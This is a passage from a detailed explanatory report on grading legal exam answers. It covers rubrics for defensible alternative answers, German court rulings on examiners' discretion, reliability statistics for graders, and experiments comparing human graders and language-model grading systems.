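| Clara, defensible no | 4 | not reached | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| David, wrong no | 1 | not reached | 1/10 = 10% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Emma, yes, with a fresh error | 4 | 4 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |

Scoring everyone out of ten penalises Clara for a view the examiner accepts as sound. She made no mistake but cannot score more than 40%, because six of the ten points are for work her solution does not require.

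Rescaling Clara's total to the 4 points she could reach overcorrects. It gives her a perfect score and places her above Emma, although Emma did equally well on A and then completed most of a harder calculation. Candidates who knew about the rescaling would also have a reason to answer no whenever B looked difficult.

Nagl proposes giving the alternative its own path, with steps weighted so that equal performance, rather than equal length, earns equal points. The examiner could keep the 4 points for A and replace B for candidates who defensibly answer no. They would get 3 points for responding to the best argument in favour of a contract and 3 for considering whether Ben owes Anna anything without one. If Clara does the first well and forgets the second, she gets 7 out of 10. That is close to Emma's 8, which seems right because both answers are good and have one gap each.

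The examiner can also avoid the problem when she writes the question. Some German exams ask for an auxiliary opinion, in which candidates who answered no must go on to discuss B as if they had answered yes. All three candidates could then earn the 6 points. David's mistake about signatures would lose him marks only in A, but if he also awarded Anna €2,600, he would lose the same 2 points as Emma.

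Either method works only if graders record why a step is missing, because a zero for B could mean that the candidate ran out of time, didn't know the law or had no reason to discuss it. Examiners won't foresee every alternative. If the first answer like Clara's turns up in the fortieth script, Nagl would have the examiner write a new version of the rubric, document the change and regrade the earlier scripts on the criteria that changed.

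### German rules on defensible answers and repeated errors

In Germany, fair treatment of Clara is a constitutional matter. According to Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, before the law changed, the Federal Administrative Court let examiners decide what was right or wrong, as long as their view was open to scholarly debate. The court denied that any general principle stopped them from marking a correct answer as wrong, and judges stepped in only in extreme cases.

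The Federal Constitutional Court ended this practice with two decisions in 1991. An exam that controls entry to a profession restricts the freedom to choose an occupation, and it is meant to keep out people who lack minimum competence. A candidate who gives a sound answer that the examiner dislikes has not shown a lack of competence. Where a question leaves room for different views, examiners therefore may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate supports it consistently with weighty arguments. Courts check this in full, with help from expert witnesses if necessary.

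Examiners still decide how hard the question was, how persuasive and well organised the answer is, and how much weight to give an error. Rozek explains that courts are reluctant to review these judgments because candidates must be treated equally. A judge sees only one candidate's case and cannot reconstruct the standards the examiner applied to the others, so reassessing the answer would mean judging that candidate by a standard applied to no one else.

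The rule protects Clara but not David, even though both wrote that there was no contract, because David's argument does not support his conclusion. It does not guarantee Clara any particular mark. But scoring her out of ten comes close to what the court prohibited, because she fails on points even though no one writes "wrong" beside her answer. The Thai regulation, which gives at most 4 out of 10 to an answer whose conclusion differs from the model answer's, has the same effect on every defensible alternative that the model answer leaves out.

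Courts have added a second rule, on errors that follow from earlier ones. A case from the administrative court in Würzburg, *Neubewertung einer Klausur in der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (VG Würzburg, 2021), illustrates it. A candidate had failed the first state examination with an average of 3.75 points, when she needed 3.8. One of her six papers concerned an unmarried couple, T and K. T had paid €175,000 towards a house on K's land and wanted his money back after they separated.

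The candidate wrongly assumed that the law of business partnerships governs such repayments whenever an unmarried couple separates. She later asked whether the rules for dividing a married couple's gains could apply by analogy. German lawyers may extend a rule by analogy only if the law has a gap. She answered that there was no gap, because partnership law already covered the case. The second examiner criticised her for the original assumption and again for denying the gap.

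The court held that this was one mistake. Her statement about the gap was wrong, but it followed logically from what she had already decided, and an examiner should credit reasoning that is internally consistent and wrong only because of an earlier error. The first examiner had given the paper 3 points and the second 2. Since their comments differed in substance only on the supposed gap, the judges concluded that the double penalty had probably lost her the point. They ordered a new second examiner to regrade the paper. A grade one point higher than the original second grade would raise her average to 3.83, above the threshold.

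The same judgment shows the limits of both rules. The candidate had also treated T's payment as a gift and complained that the examiners had penalised a defensible view. VG Würzburg agreed that some scholars support that view, but she had adopted it without mentioning the controversy, which was the central problem of the question. The court allowed the examiners to mark her down for the missing discussion, in effect making credit depend on the reasoning.

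Nagl cites rulings from two other courts on how much a repeated error may count. In 2018, a court in Braunschweig ruled that penalising a follow-on error again is impermissible double counting. In 2024, a court in Lüneburg left the remaining weight of such an error to the examiner. David wrote nothing on B, so the examiner has no consistent reasoning to reward. But if she gives him 0 out of 6, a mistake that lost him 3 points in A will have lost him 9 in total. She needs a rule for such cases before she sees the scripts.

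Candidates sometimes seek credit for work the question did not require. In VG Würzburg's *Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2020), a candidate wanted credit for several pages on the conditions for issuing a default judgment. The question required her to examine whether an objection to such a judgment was admissible, which does not depend on those conditions. The court refused, partly because credit for superfluous work would disadvantage candidates who had correctly left it out. By the same reasoning, if Clara found no contract and calculated the damages anyway, without being asked for an auxiliary opinion, she would have no claim to the points for B.

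### Fatal errors

Some mistakes seem too serious for the ordinary loss of points. One example is the promise of full damages in the café answer that scored 6 out of 10. An examiner can handle such mistakes by deducting points, capping the mark, or leaving the penalty to the grader's discretion.

Sharma and colleagues deduct points for errors. Their criteria have weights from −5 to +5, with −4 and −5 reserved for errors severe enough to make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. A report's score is the sum of the weights it earns, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights for a task add up to 80, a report that meets every positive criterion but also makes a −5 error scores 75 out of 80, or 94%. From that score, a reader could hardly tell that the report contains an error that supposedly invalidates all of it. In the café rubric, a deduction for the false promise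 would also come close to penalizing one oversight twice, because the answer has already lost 2 points for ignoring the phone.

A ceiling instead limits the total score. For example, the examiner could decide that an answer promising Paul full damages without considering his own carelessness may score at most 4 out of 10. This fits the idea of a fatal error better, since strong work elsewhere in the answer cannot raise the score above the limit. But a single sentence can then decide the result, so graders have to agree on exactly which sentences count, and they often don't. Nagl reports that examiners disagree about which errors should fail a script by themselves. He favours defining them in advance, with a written reason for each deduction. Polish examiners failed three AI-written judgments for errors of this kind, even though an automated grader had given the judgments high marks.

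Without such a definition, each examiner decides how much an error weighs, and a candidate will find that decision hard to challenge. The candidate in the 2021 Würzburg case had assumed, with no basis in the facts, that T owned part of the house before it became part of K's land. She called this a small inaccuracy because she had identified the right owner. The examiners saw it as a massive failure to understand the difference between a contract and a transfer of property. The court let their view stand because the mistake concerned the foundations of civil law and the correct result did not make it less serious.

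### From points to a grade

Once the points are final, the examiner may have to convert them into an official grade. Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg's *Verordnung über eine Noten- und Punkteskala*, the German regulation on the 18-point scale, defines the grades in words, without percentages. A mark from 4 to 6, "sufficient", is for work that still meets average requirements despite its defects. A mark from 7 to 9, "satisfactory", is for work that meets them in every respect, and 10 to 12 is for work above them.

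The conversion key can affect a grade more than any single row of the rubric. Suppose a script earns 60% of the raw points. If the examiner multiplies that share by 18, the script gets 10.8, or 11 after rounding, which is above average. If she sets the lowest pass, 4, at half of the points and spreads the remaining grades evenly up to 18, it gets 6.8, or 7, which is four grade points and one category lower.

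A candidate in the 1976 exam for tax agents argued for a fixed pass line. The ruling, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, rejected this argument and held that avoiding more than half of the possible errors does not automatically amount to a "sufficient" performance. This makes sense, because half marks on a very hard paper show more skill than half marks on a very easy one. Without a fixed pass line, however, two examiners who award the same points can still give different grades.

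Nagl would have ordinary software apply the examiner's key, partly because language models have made errors when adding numbers. The better reason is consistency. A fixed formula gives equal grades for equal points, while a model that chooses the grade itself may apply a slightly different key to each script.

### Quality that nobody listed in advance

All of these methods assume that examiners can say beforehand what a good answer contains. The education researcher D. Royce Sadler disputed this in a 2009 article, *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, arguing that criteria fixed in advance cannot fully capture quality. Nagl cites him and accepts that this may be true of weighing, judgment and persuasiveness.

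The café rubric partly supports the objection. One candidate might cover all eight rows in table order and give each the same space. Another might cover seven, pass quickly over what nobody would dispute, and spend most of her answer on whether Paul's carelessness or Dana's did more to cause the fall. Many lawyers would rather hire the second, but the first gets the higher mark. Adding a row for "good judgment" would not solve this, because graders would have to decide what it means and would again be marking by overall impression.

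Poor criteria can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, reports a test in which carelessly generated rubrics cut a model's accuracy at judging answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. It concludes that rubrics are fundamentally unsuited to some cases. The test used rubrics written by software, so it is weak evidence about those that expert examiners write and revise.

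Unrestricted points for overall impression would let graders reward the second candidate, but would also bring back the differences between graders that the rubric was supposed to reduce. Nagl would allow a small component with a written reason, which is a better reply to Sadler. The examiner states what the component may reward, such as a sensible weighting of the issues or a sound solution that nobody foresaw. In the café exam, the second candidate could get 1 point out of 10 for concentrating on the real dispute, and a colleague could read the reason and disagree with it.

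Such a component has to stay small to remain a supplement, which limits how far it can correct a low score. One extra point would raise Clara from 4 to 5 out of 10, whereas a separate path gave her 7. One point could still change a result, since the candidate in Würzburg missed her threshold by 0.05. It is not known whether graders would use such a component consistently, and Nagl lists these hybrid schemes among the designs that researchers still need to test.

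## How consistency between graders is measured

Researchers test whether graders apply a rubric consistently by having two or more people mark the same scripts and summarizing the differences in one number. They can calculate this number in several ways, and the same marks can get a perfect result on one measure and a mediocre result on another.

### Three graders and five scripts

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess mark five scripts on the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is the lowest pass. Sam gives every script three points more than Ruth does. Tess is as strict as Ruth on average but differs from her by one point on four of the scripts.

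| Script | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Candidates who pass | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The common measures compare Ruth with her two colleagues as follows:

| Measure | Ruth and Sam | Ruth and Tess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | .94 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | .60 | .94 |
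| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | .94 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .65 | .95 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .55 | .94 |
| Candidates whose result changes | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Exact agreement is the percentage of scripts to which both graders give the same mark. It counts a one-point difference the same as a ten-point one, and it can be high by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of candidates at random will agree on about 82% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models that rate the safety of AI output, found cases where overlap was high but agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

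The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a rising straight line:

r = covariance of the two sets of marks ÷ (SD of the first set × SD of the second set)

Sam gives every candidate three points more than Ruth does. Adding a constant doesn't change r, so their marks correlate perfectly, even though he passes three candidates whom she fails. Tess's marks correlate less closely with Ruth's, but only one of her pass/fail results differs. Nagl points out that a uniform shift doesn't affect a ranking but can change who passes. Such a shift matters less on the older American bar exam, where scaling removes it, than under an absolute standard.

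Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two random graders above would score 0. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) extends the idea to marks on a scale by squaring the differences, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference on the same script ÷ average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

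For Ruth and Sam this is 1 − 9 ÷ 22.6, or .60. QWK is the most common measure in the studies collected by *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). Sam's leniency lowers QWK, but an examiner could not identify the cause from that figure alone. Subtracting three from each of Sam's marks would correct them. Another pair of graders with a QWK of .60 might rank the scripts differently from each other, and subtraction would not fix that.

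The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a share of variance, the square of the standard deviation:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from grader severity + remaining variance)

This is the absolute-agreement version. The consistency version leaves grader severity out of the denominator, so Ruth and Sam score 1.00 on it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them indicates a systematic difference between graders. The absolute version is the relevant one for an exam with a fixed pass mark. If a study reports "an ICC" without naming the version, readers cannot tell whether the figure counts severity as an error.

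Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Unlike kappa, Krippendorff's alpha pools all graders' marks to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance. It can handle any number of graders, and they need not all mark every script. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), four members of a larger group marked each assignment, so the researchers used alpha instead of a measure that needed a complete set of marks. They also warn that alpha understates agreement when one mark dominates, and they calculated a second coefficient as a check. If nearly every candidate passes, a low alpha may therefore reflect the lack of variation in marks rather than frequent disagreement. Reporting the raw percentage agreement alongside alpha helps readers judge whether this is the case.

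### Reliability depends on the candidates too

Classical test theory treats each mark as the sum of a true score and an error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average over hypothetical repetitions of the measurement, which here means marking by many comparable graders. If all of these graders overrate long answers, the true score of a long answer is higher than the mark it deserves.

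Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from true scores:

reliability = true-score variance ÷ (true-score variance + error variance)

Nagl cites a single-grader reliability of .58 from a 1968 study of 17 American law professors. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100. At that reliability, 58 of the 100 comes from differences in true scores and 42 from grading error.

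The same graders would have lower reliability with a more uniform group of candidates. If the true-score variance fell from 58 to 29 and the error variance stayed at 42, reliability would drop to .41, even with equally careful grading. Albanese (2016), who directed testing and research at NCBE, showed this effect by repeatedly sampling 30 essays from real bar exam results. As he narrowed the spread of the essay grades, their correlation with the total written score mostly fell in proportion. He warned graders not to widen the spread artificially, since essays should get different grades only if their quality differs.

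### What another grader adds

Averaging the marks of several graders leaves the true-score variance at 58 but divides the error variance by the number of graders. With two graders the error falls from 42 to 21, and reliability rises to 58 ÷ (58 + 21), or .73. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses this for any number of graders, k, and any single-grader reliability, r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

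| Graders | Reliability of their average mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | .58 |
| 2 | .73 |
| 3 | .81 |
| 7 | .91 |
| 17 | .96 |

Adding a second grader raises reliability by .15, while adding ten more after the seventh raises it by only .05 in total. Albanese gives .90 as the usual minimum for high-stakes tests, and it would take seven of these graders to reach that on a single essay.

The formula also applies to the number of questions. Cutting a 190-question multiple-choice test with a reliability of .92 to eight questions of the same kind would lower its reliability to .33.

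All these projections assume that the added graders or questions are as good as the existing ones and that their errors are independent. German law does not forbid a second examiner from seeing the first mark, and Nagl reports that graders tend to give marks closer to one they have already seen. The two marks may then agree closely because the second grader has repeated the first grader's mistake, so averaging them removes less error than the formula predicts.

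### Near the pass mark

A reliability of .58 doesn't tell a candidate how far off her mark might be. For that, examiners use the standard error of measurement (SEM), the standard deviation of the grading errors. Since reliability is 1 minus the error share of the variance, rearranging gives:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.42 ≈ 6.5 marks

If the errors follow a bell curve, a script's mark will fall within 6.5 marks of its true score about two thirds of the time. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and Nora's true score is 53. A single grader would give her between 46.5 and 59.5 about two thirds of the time, and would fail her 32% of the time.

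| True score | Chance of failing with one grader | With the average of two | With the average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| 53 | 32% | 26% | 11% |
| 56 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 60 | 6% | 1% | below 0.1% |

Adding a second grader helps Nora only a little, and it hardly helps someone with a true score of 51. No affordable number of graders makes the decision reliable for candidates right at the pass mark.

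The effect on a whole group depends on how many candidates are near the pass mark of 50. Among 1,000 candidates whose marks average 60 and whose true scores also follow a bell curve, one grader per script would fail about 159. About 94 of these have true scores of 50 or more and should have passed. Another 30 candidates pass with true scores below 50. Averaging two graders' marks cuts the wrongful fails to about 61 and the wrongful passes to about 25.

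In this example, more than half of a single grader's failing marks are wrong, because most of the group is good enough to pass. A candidate who gets 48 has roughly a 73% chance of a true score above the pass mark. If the group averaged 40 instead, that chance would be about 14%. This is a good reason to regrade narrow fails in an exam that most people pass, and narrow passes in one that most people fail.

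Lee and Harris distinguish classification accuracy (whether the result matches the true score) from classification consistency (whether a repeat of the exam would produce the same result). The calculation above concerns accuracy. They also warn that the SEM usually varies along the scale. A figure of 6.5 for all scripts may therefore be too high or too low at 50, where it matters most. Few candidates pass or fail on a single essay, and errors on different questions partly cancel, so an exam total is more reliable than the score on any one question.

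### Questions and occasions

A candidate can also be unlucky with the questions. *Bar Examining and Reliability* (Case, 2003) describes each question as a sample of those that examiners might have asked on a topic. Candidates who do well on one negligence question will usually do well on another, but they won't rank in exactly the same order. An ICC between graders of the same essay doesn't measure this variation, so graders can agree almost perfectly on an exam whose results would change with different questions.

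Generalizability theory separates the sources of error. Researchers collect marks from several graders on several questions, sometimes on several occasions, and estimate how much variance each source contributes. They then calculate how reliable other combinations would be. With every grader marking every question, the error that affects the ranking of candidates is:

relative error = (candidate × question variance ÷ number of questions) + (candidate × grader variance ÷ number of graders) + (remaining variance ÷ (questions × graders))

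Candidate × question variance arises when different candidates do well on different questions, and candidate × grader variance arises when graders rank the same candidates differently. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between candidates divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error.

Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, gives an example in which the variance between people is .298, the person × task variance is .493, the person × grader variance is zero to three decimals, and the remainder is .148. Those figures lead to these coefficients:

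| Tasks | Graders per task | Marks per person | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | .70 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | .73 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | .82 |

Tripling the graders barely helps, because they already rank candidates in much the same order. Even an unlimited number of graders on five tasks would reach a reliability of only .75. Doubling the tasks helps much more and requires less grading in total. The case for adding graders would be stronger on an exam whose graders disagree as much as the law professors did. Unlike extra graders, which burden only the examiners, extra questions also take up candidates' time.

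Judging candidates against a fixed pass mark involves more error than ranking them, because hard questions and severe graders can lower everyone's marks without changing the ranking. The dependability coefficient includes these shifts as error, so it is never higher than the generalizability coefficient, which excludes them. In a teaching example with three tasks and two graders, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, reports a generalizability coefficient of .74 and a dependability coefficient of .68.

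Occasions matter because a candidate may have a bad day, and a grader may mark the same script differently on Friday than on Monday. For an automated grader, the closest equivalent to marking on a second occasion is running the same program again. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated marks to show that such a check can prove little. Repeated runs of one model with one instruction agreed at a median alpha of .93. When the analysis also counted differences between models and between wordings of the instruction as error, the coefficient for a single mark was .74. Averaging five runs raised it only to .78, while averaging four marks, from two models with two wordings each, raised it to .88. Kishore chose the size of each error when generating the data, so the figures don't show how real models behave, but the same arithmetic applies to any grader that repeats its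 own mistakes.

### When a machine agrees with humans better than they agree with each other

Studies of automated graders often compare the machine's agreement with human graders to the human graders' agreement with each other. Higher agreement for the machine does not reliably show that it grades better than people do, because human graders make errors.

Imagine an automated grader that gives every script its true score. It still can't match one human's marks perfectly, because those marks contain errors. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, proves that its correlation with them is the square root of their reliability. The covariance between the true scores and the human marks is just the true-score variance, 58, because the errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives:

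58 ÷ (√58 × √100) = √0.58 ≈ .76

The covariance between two humans' marks is the same, but both sets of marks now contain errors, so their correlation is 58 ÷ (√100 × √100), or .58. A machine that reaches .65 exceeds the agreement between the humans but is still well short of perfect.

The comparison between machine and human graders is less fair when researchers test the machine against an average of several human marks but test the humans against each other's single marks, because an average contains less error than a single mark.

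| Compared with | Error-free grader | Grader with as much error as one human |
|---|---|---|
| One human | .76 | .58 |
| Average of two humans | .86 | .65 |
| Average of seventeen humans | .98 | .75 |

A machine exactly as good as one human grader would correlate .65 with the average of two human graders, and could be reported as beating humans, who correlate .58 with each other. Even a machine with a reliability of .36, and so more than twice a human's error variance, would correlate .59 with the average of seventeen.

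Uto found this pattern in a real set of essays by English learners. Averaged over six traits, the two human graders agreed with each other at a QWK of .50, which is the usual benchmark. A program trained on such essays beat that benchmark, reaching .54 against the average of the two graders' marks. This was slightly below the .58 expected of another human grader with similar errors. An error-free grader would be expected to reach .82.

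A fairer test compares each human grader with the median of the others, and the machine with the human median, so that both have the same advantage. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) used this test in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* to reanalyse three studies in which language models judged computer code or descriptions of it. The best model from each study did worse than the human baseline overall. The test needs at least four human graders, because with three, each person would be compared with the median of only two marks, which is not much steadier than a single mark.

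Looking only at disputed scripts can also make an outside grader seem better than the people who disagreed. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a coin toss is certain to match one of them. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with random labels. He and colleagues found that a human who played no part in selecting the disputed items could also appear to outperform the people whose disagreement defined them.

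Researchers can instead correct for the human error. A machine whose marks correlate at .70 with one human's has reached 92% of the maximum possible correlation, .76. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a related measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which compares the machine's marks with estimated true scores. Researchers need more than one human mark on at least a sample of scripts to estimate these scores.

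Correcting for human error does not show whether the humans were the right ones to imitate. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were .43 to .61 with three experts and .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so adjusting for human error did not reveal the conflict between the panels.

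The figures of .76 and .58 assume that human errors average zero, have the same variance for every grader, and are unrelated to the true scores and to one another. They also assume that the machine's errors are unrelated to the humans'. Shared bias breaks these assumptions. Suppose 8 of the 58 units of true-score variance come from a habit, common to all the human graders, of rewarding length regardless of quality. A grader that measured only quality would correlate with one human at √0.50, or .71. A machine that reproduced the habit perfectly would reach .76 and appear to be the better grader. Kishore simulated machine marks with a bias towards length that the humans did not share, and the machine marks still met the usual standards for agreement. The bias was visible only when Kishore checked whether the gap between machine and human marks grew with the length of the answer.

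## Experiments in which several people grade the same scripts

Researchers can measure how much a mark depends on the grader by giving the same scripts to several people who don't see one another's marks. Few have done this in law, and their experiments are small. In all of them, experts who graded without a point scheme differed widely. The one direct test of a point scheme suggests that a scheme can remove nearly half of the spread in marks.

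### American professors and a contracts question

In the 1960s, professors at 16 American law schools put the same one-hour contracts question in their final exams, and each sent in five answers. Klein and Hart then had every professor grade copies of all 80 on a five-point scale (*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, 1968). Nagl, who counts 17 professors, adds that they had no scoring guide.

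The reliability of a single professor's marks was .58, and that of the whole panel's average was .96. Klein and Hart concluded that the professors agreed highly on how to grade the papers. That fairly describes the profession, since the average ranking would barely change with another panel, but it is less reassuring for a student whose paper only one professor reads. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had similarly found that more than half of the variation in marks for the same papers, written by students for college admission, was random error or the personal taste of individual readers.

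Klein and Hart also compared the professors' average marks with other facts about the answers and their writers:

| Compared with the professors' average mark | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Handwriting quality | .25 |
| Score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) | .45 |
| Length of the answer | .56 |
| First-year law school grades | .62 |
| Average mark from two laymen | .63 |
| LSAT score and length combined | .68 |

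At a reliability of .58, one more professor's marks should correlate at about .75 with the average of such a panel. Someone who knew only a candidate's admission score and the length of the answer could therefore predict the panel's average mark almost as well as a law professor who had read the answer. This doesn't prove that the professors rewarded length, because strong candidates notice more issues and need more words to discuss them.

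Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, looked more closely at 79 of these essays. High grades went to students who wrote about the major issues rather than the minor ones, and who argued both sides while arguing strongly for one conclusion. Legal jargon also correlated with high grades, and poor handwriting and errors of composition with low ones. The first two findings are encouraging, because both habits are part of good legal work. Jargon is harder to interpret, since a student who writes "consideration" may understand the doctrine or may only sound like a lawyer. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give graders the same argument in technical and in plain language.

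### Fifteen German scripts and 23 graders

Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every correction a different grade"), ran a similar experiment in Munich. He took 15 answers that third-semester students had written in a two-hour mock exam in administrative law, on a case about a revoked pub licence. Of the 30 graders he approached, 23 returned their marks. Nearly all of them had started or finished a doctorate in law or had done well in a state exam, as is usual for people who mark such papers in Germany.

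Each grader marked ten scripts from 0 to 18, where 4 is the lowest pass. They had the model solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld deliberately gave no instructions on how to grade. Every script received 15 or 16 marks. These six show the pattern:

| Script | Average | Lowest mark | Highest mark | Graders who failed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 2 | 5 | 11 of 15 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 2 | 7 | 7 of 16 |
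| 2 | 4.3 | 2 | 6 | 6 of 16 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 3 | 11 | 1 of 15 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 4 | 14 | none |
| 7 | 14.1 | 10 | 17 | none |

Across the 15 scripts, the gap between the highest and lowest mark averaged 6.47 points. Every script got at least one pass, and eight also got at least one fail. Four scripts had averages below the pass mark, yet 27 of their 61 individual marks were passes.

The figure of 6.47 compares the luckiest candidates with the unluckiest, and it would have been smaller with fewer graders. The standard deviation of the marks for one script averaged 1.85, so two graders picked at random would typically differ by about two points, which is still a lot on this scale. In its state exam, Bavaria averages two marks that differ by up to two points and calls in a third grader when they differ by three or more. About a third of all the possible pairs of marks in Hufeld's data differ by three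 or more.

Hufeld also calculated reliability for three sets of five scripts and got .62, .86 and .50. He suggests that graders agree better on some scripts than on others. A simpler explanation for the .86 is that the scripts in that set had averages from 3.0 to 14.1, a much wider span than in the other sets, and reliability rises when candidates differ more. The graders disagreed about as much on that set as on the others. Their marks for a script had an average standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 1.8 and 2.0 in the other sets.

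Hufeld warns against applying his figures to the state exam, where more experienced people mark five-hour papers. His graders worked unpaid and knew what he was studying. He argues that this would, if anything, have made them more careful, though people who mark as a favour might also take less trouble. Bad handwriting, a common excuse, cannot explain the spread in marks, because students had typed 14 of the 15 scripts.

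### What a point scheme changed

Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, tested a remedy on another administrative-law mock exam at the same university. Martin Heidebach, who ran the course, marked the papers and chose 16 that covered the range of grades. Fourteen paid graders, who all had the model solution, then marked all 16 papers. Eight of them also received Heidebach's scheme, which assigned raw points to each section of the solution and came with a table for converting the total into a grade. The graders did not know there were two groups.

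| | Six graders without the scheme | Eight graders with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest mark | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Average gap on scripts with averages below 4 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Gap between the strictest and most lenient grader's averages | 3.00 | 1.94 |

The scheme improved agreement most on weak scripts. One script got marks from 0 to 6 without the scheme and only 2s and 3s with it. Another got a 2 from all eight graders who used the scheme. The largest disagreement without the scheme was 11 points.

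The gap of 5.25 is smaller than Hufeld's 6.47 only because six graders produce fewer extreme marks than sixteen. Measured by standard deviation (2.01 against 1.85), the graders without a scheme disagreed slightly more than Hufeld's did. The comparison with 2.94 understates the benefit of the scheme, because the group that used it was larger and would normally have the wider gap.

The scripts' average marks ranged from 1.25 to 14.75 with the scheme and from 2.0 to 13.3 without it, so the scheme did not produce agreement by pushing every mark towards the middle. Combining these averages with the spread of marks for each script gives a single-grader reliability of roughly .90 with the scheme and .65 without it. Both figures would be lower for an ordinary set of scripts, because Heidebach chose these to differ.

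### What the two groups can and cannot show

Strecker and colleagues had different people grade with and without the scheme, so the scheme is only one possible reason for the difference. The group without it may have included an unusually erratic grader, who would have a large effect in a group of six. Random assignment would let researchers calculate how often chance alone produces a difference this large, but Strecker and colleagues don't report assigning graders randomly. Having the same people grade the scripts both ways would create another problem, because they would remember their first marks.

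A paired t-test on the 16 scripts gave a p-value of .013. Strecker and colleagues decline to call the result significant, because they did not check whether the data suited the test. A more serious problem is that the test treats the scripts as 16 independent pieces of evidence, although the same 14 people marked all of them. A grader's erratic habits affect every script, so the evidence is closer to a comparison of six people with eight.

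The scheme also combined a list of points with a conversion table. Without the table, each grader had to decide alone how much of the solution a candidate needed for a 4. Some of the improvement, especially around the pass mark, may therefore come from the table. Adding a third group of graders who had the list but no table could separate the two effects.

Agreement among graders also does not show that their marks were right. Heidebach, applying his own scheme, gave one script a 10. The eight graders who used the same scheme gave it 5.6 on average, while those without it gave it 6.8, which was closer to his mark. Over all the scripts, the average of the group with the scheme was closer to his marks (0.73 points away, against 1.18), but this is partly because he had written the scheme and used it himself.

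Even with these reservations, the evidence favours the scheme. It greatly reduced disagreement between graders, lowering both differences in severity and disputes over individual scripts. An exam board could cheaply repeat the experiment with random assignment and more graders.

### The same scheme given to software

Strecker and colleagues also had two automated systems grade the 16 scripts. KlausurenKIste, built by a start-up, matches each paragraph of an answer to a part of the model solution. DeepWrite, from a university project in Passau, grades the answer in larger sections. Each used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers measured how far the systems' marks were from the average of the human marks, with Heidebach's mark counted twice.

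| System and model | Average distance without the scheme | Average distance with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| KlausurenKIste, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.79 | 1.57 |
| KlausurenKIste, GPT-4o | 2.74 | 2.42 |
| DeepWrite, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.64 | 2.12 |
| DeepWrite, GPT-4o | 1.95 | 2.50 |

The scheme brought the marks of three of the four combinations closer to the humans' marks. The exception was DeepWrite with GPT-4o, whose marks moved further away but distinguished better between candidates. Without the scheme, it gave every script between 3 and 8 points, including a 7 for the best paper, which the humans put at 14.25. Marks in such a narrow range are never very far from the average, but they hardly distinguish between candidates. With the scheme, it gave that paper a 15, and the correlation between its marks and the human average rose from .68 to .84. The distance grew because its marks were now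 about 2.5 points too high on average, which an examiner could largely correct by subtracting a constant.

Strecker and colleagues conclude that software can already grade more objectively than an average human who has no grading scheme. Their evidence is that marks from the best version of each system scattered less around the human average than the six graders' marks did. But they picked those versions after seeing which came closest to that average, and an examiner with a new exam would have to choose a version beforehand. The comparison also favours a system that avoids extreme marks, as DeepWrite's best version did.

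### Shared criteria in other studies

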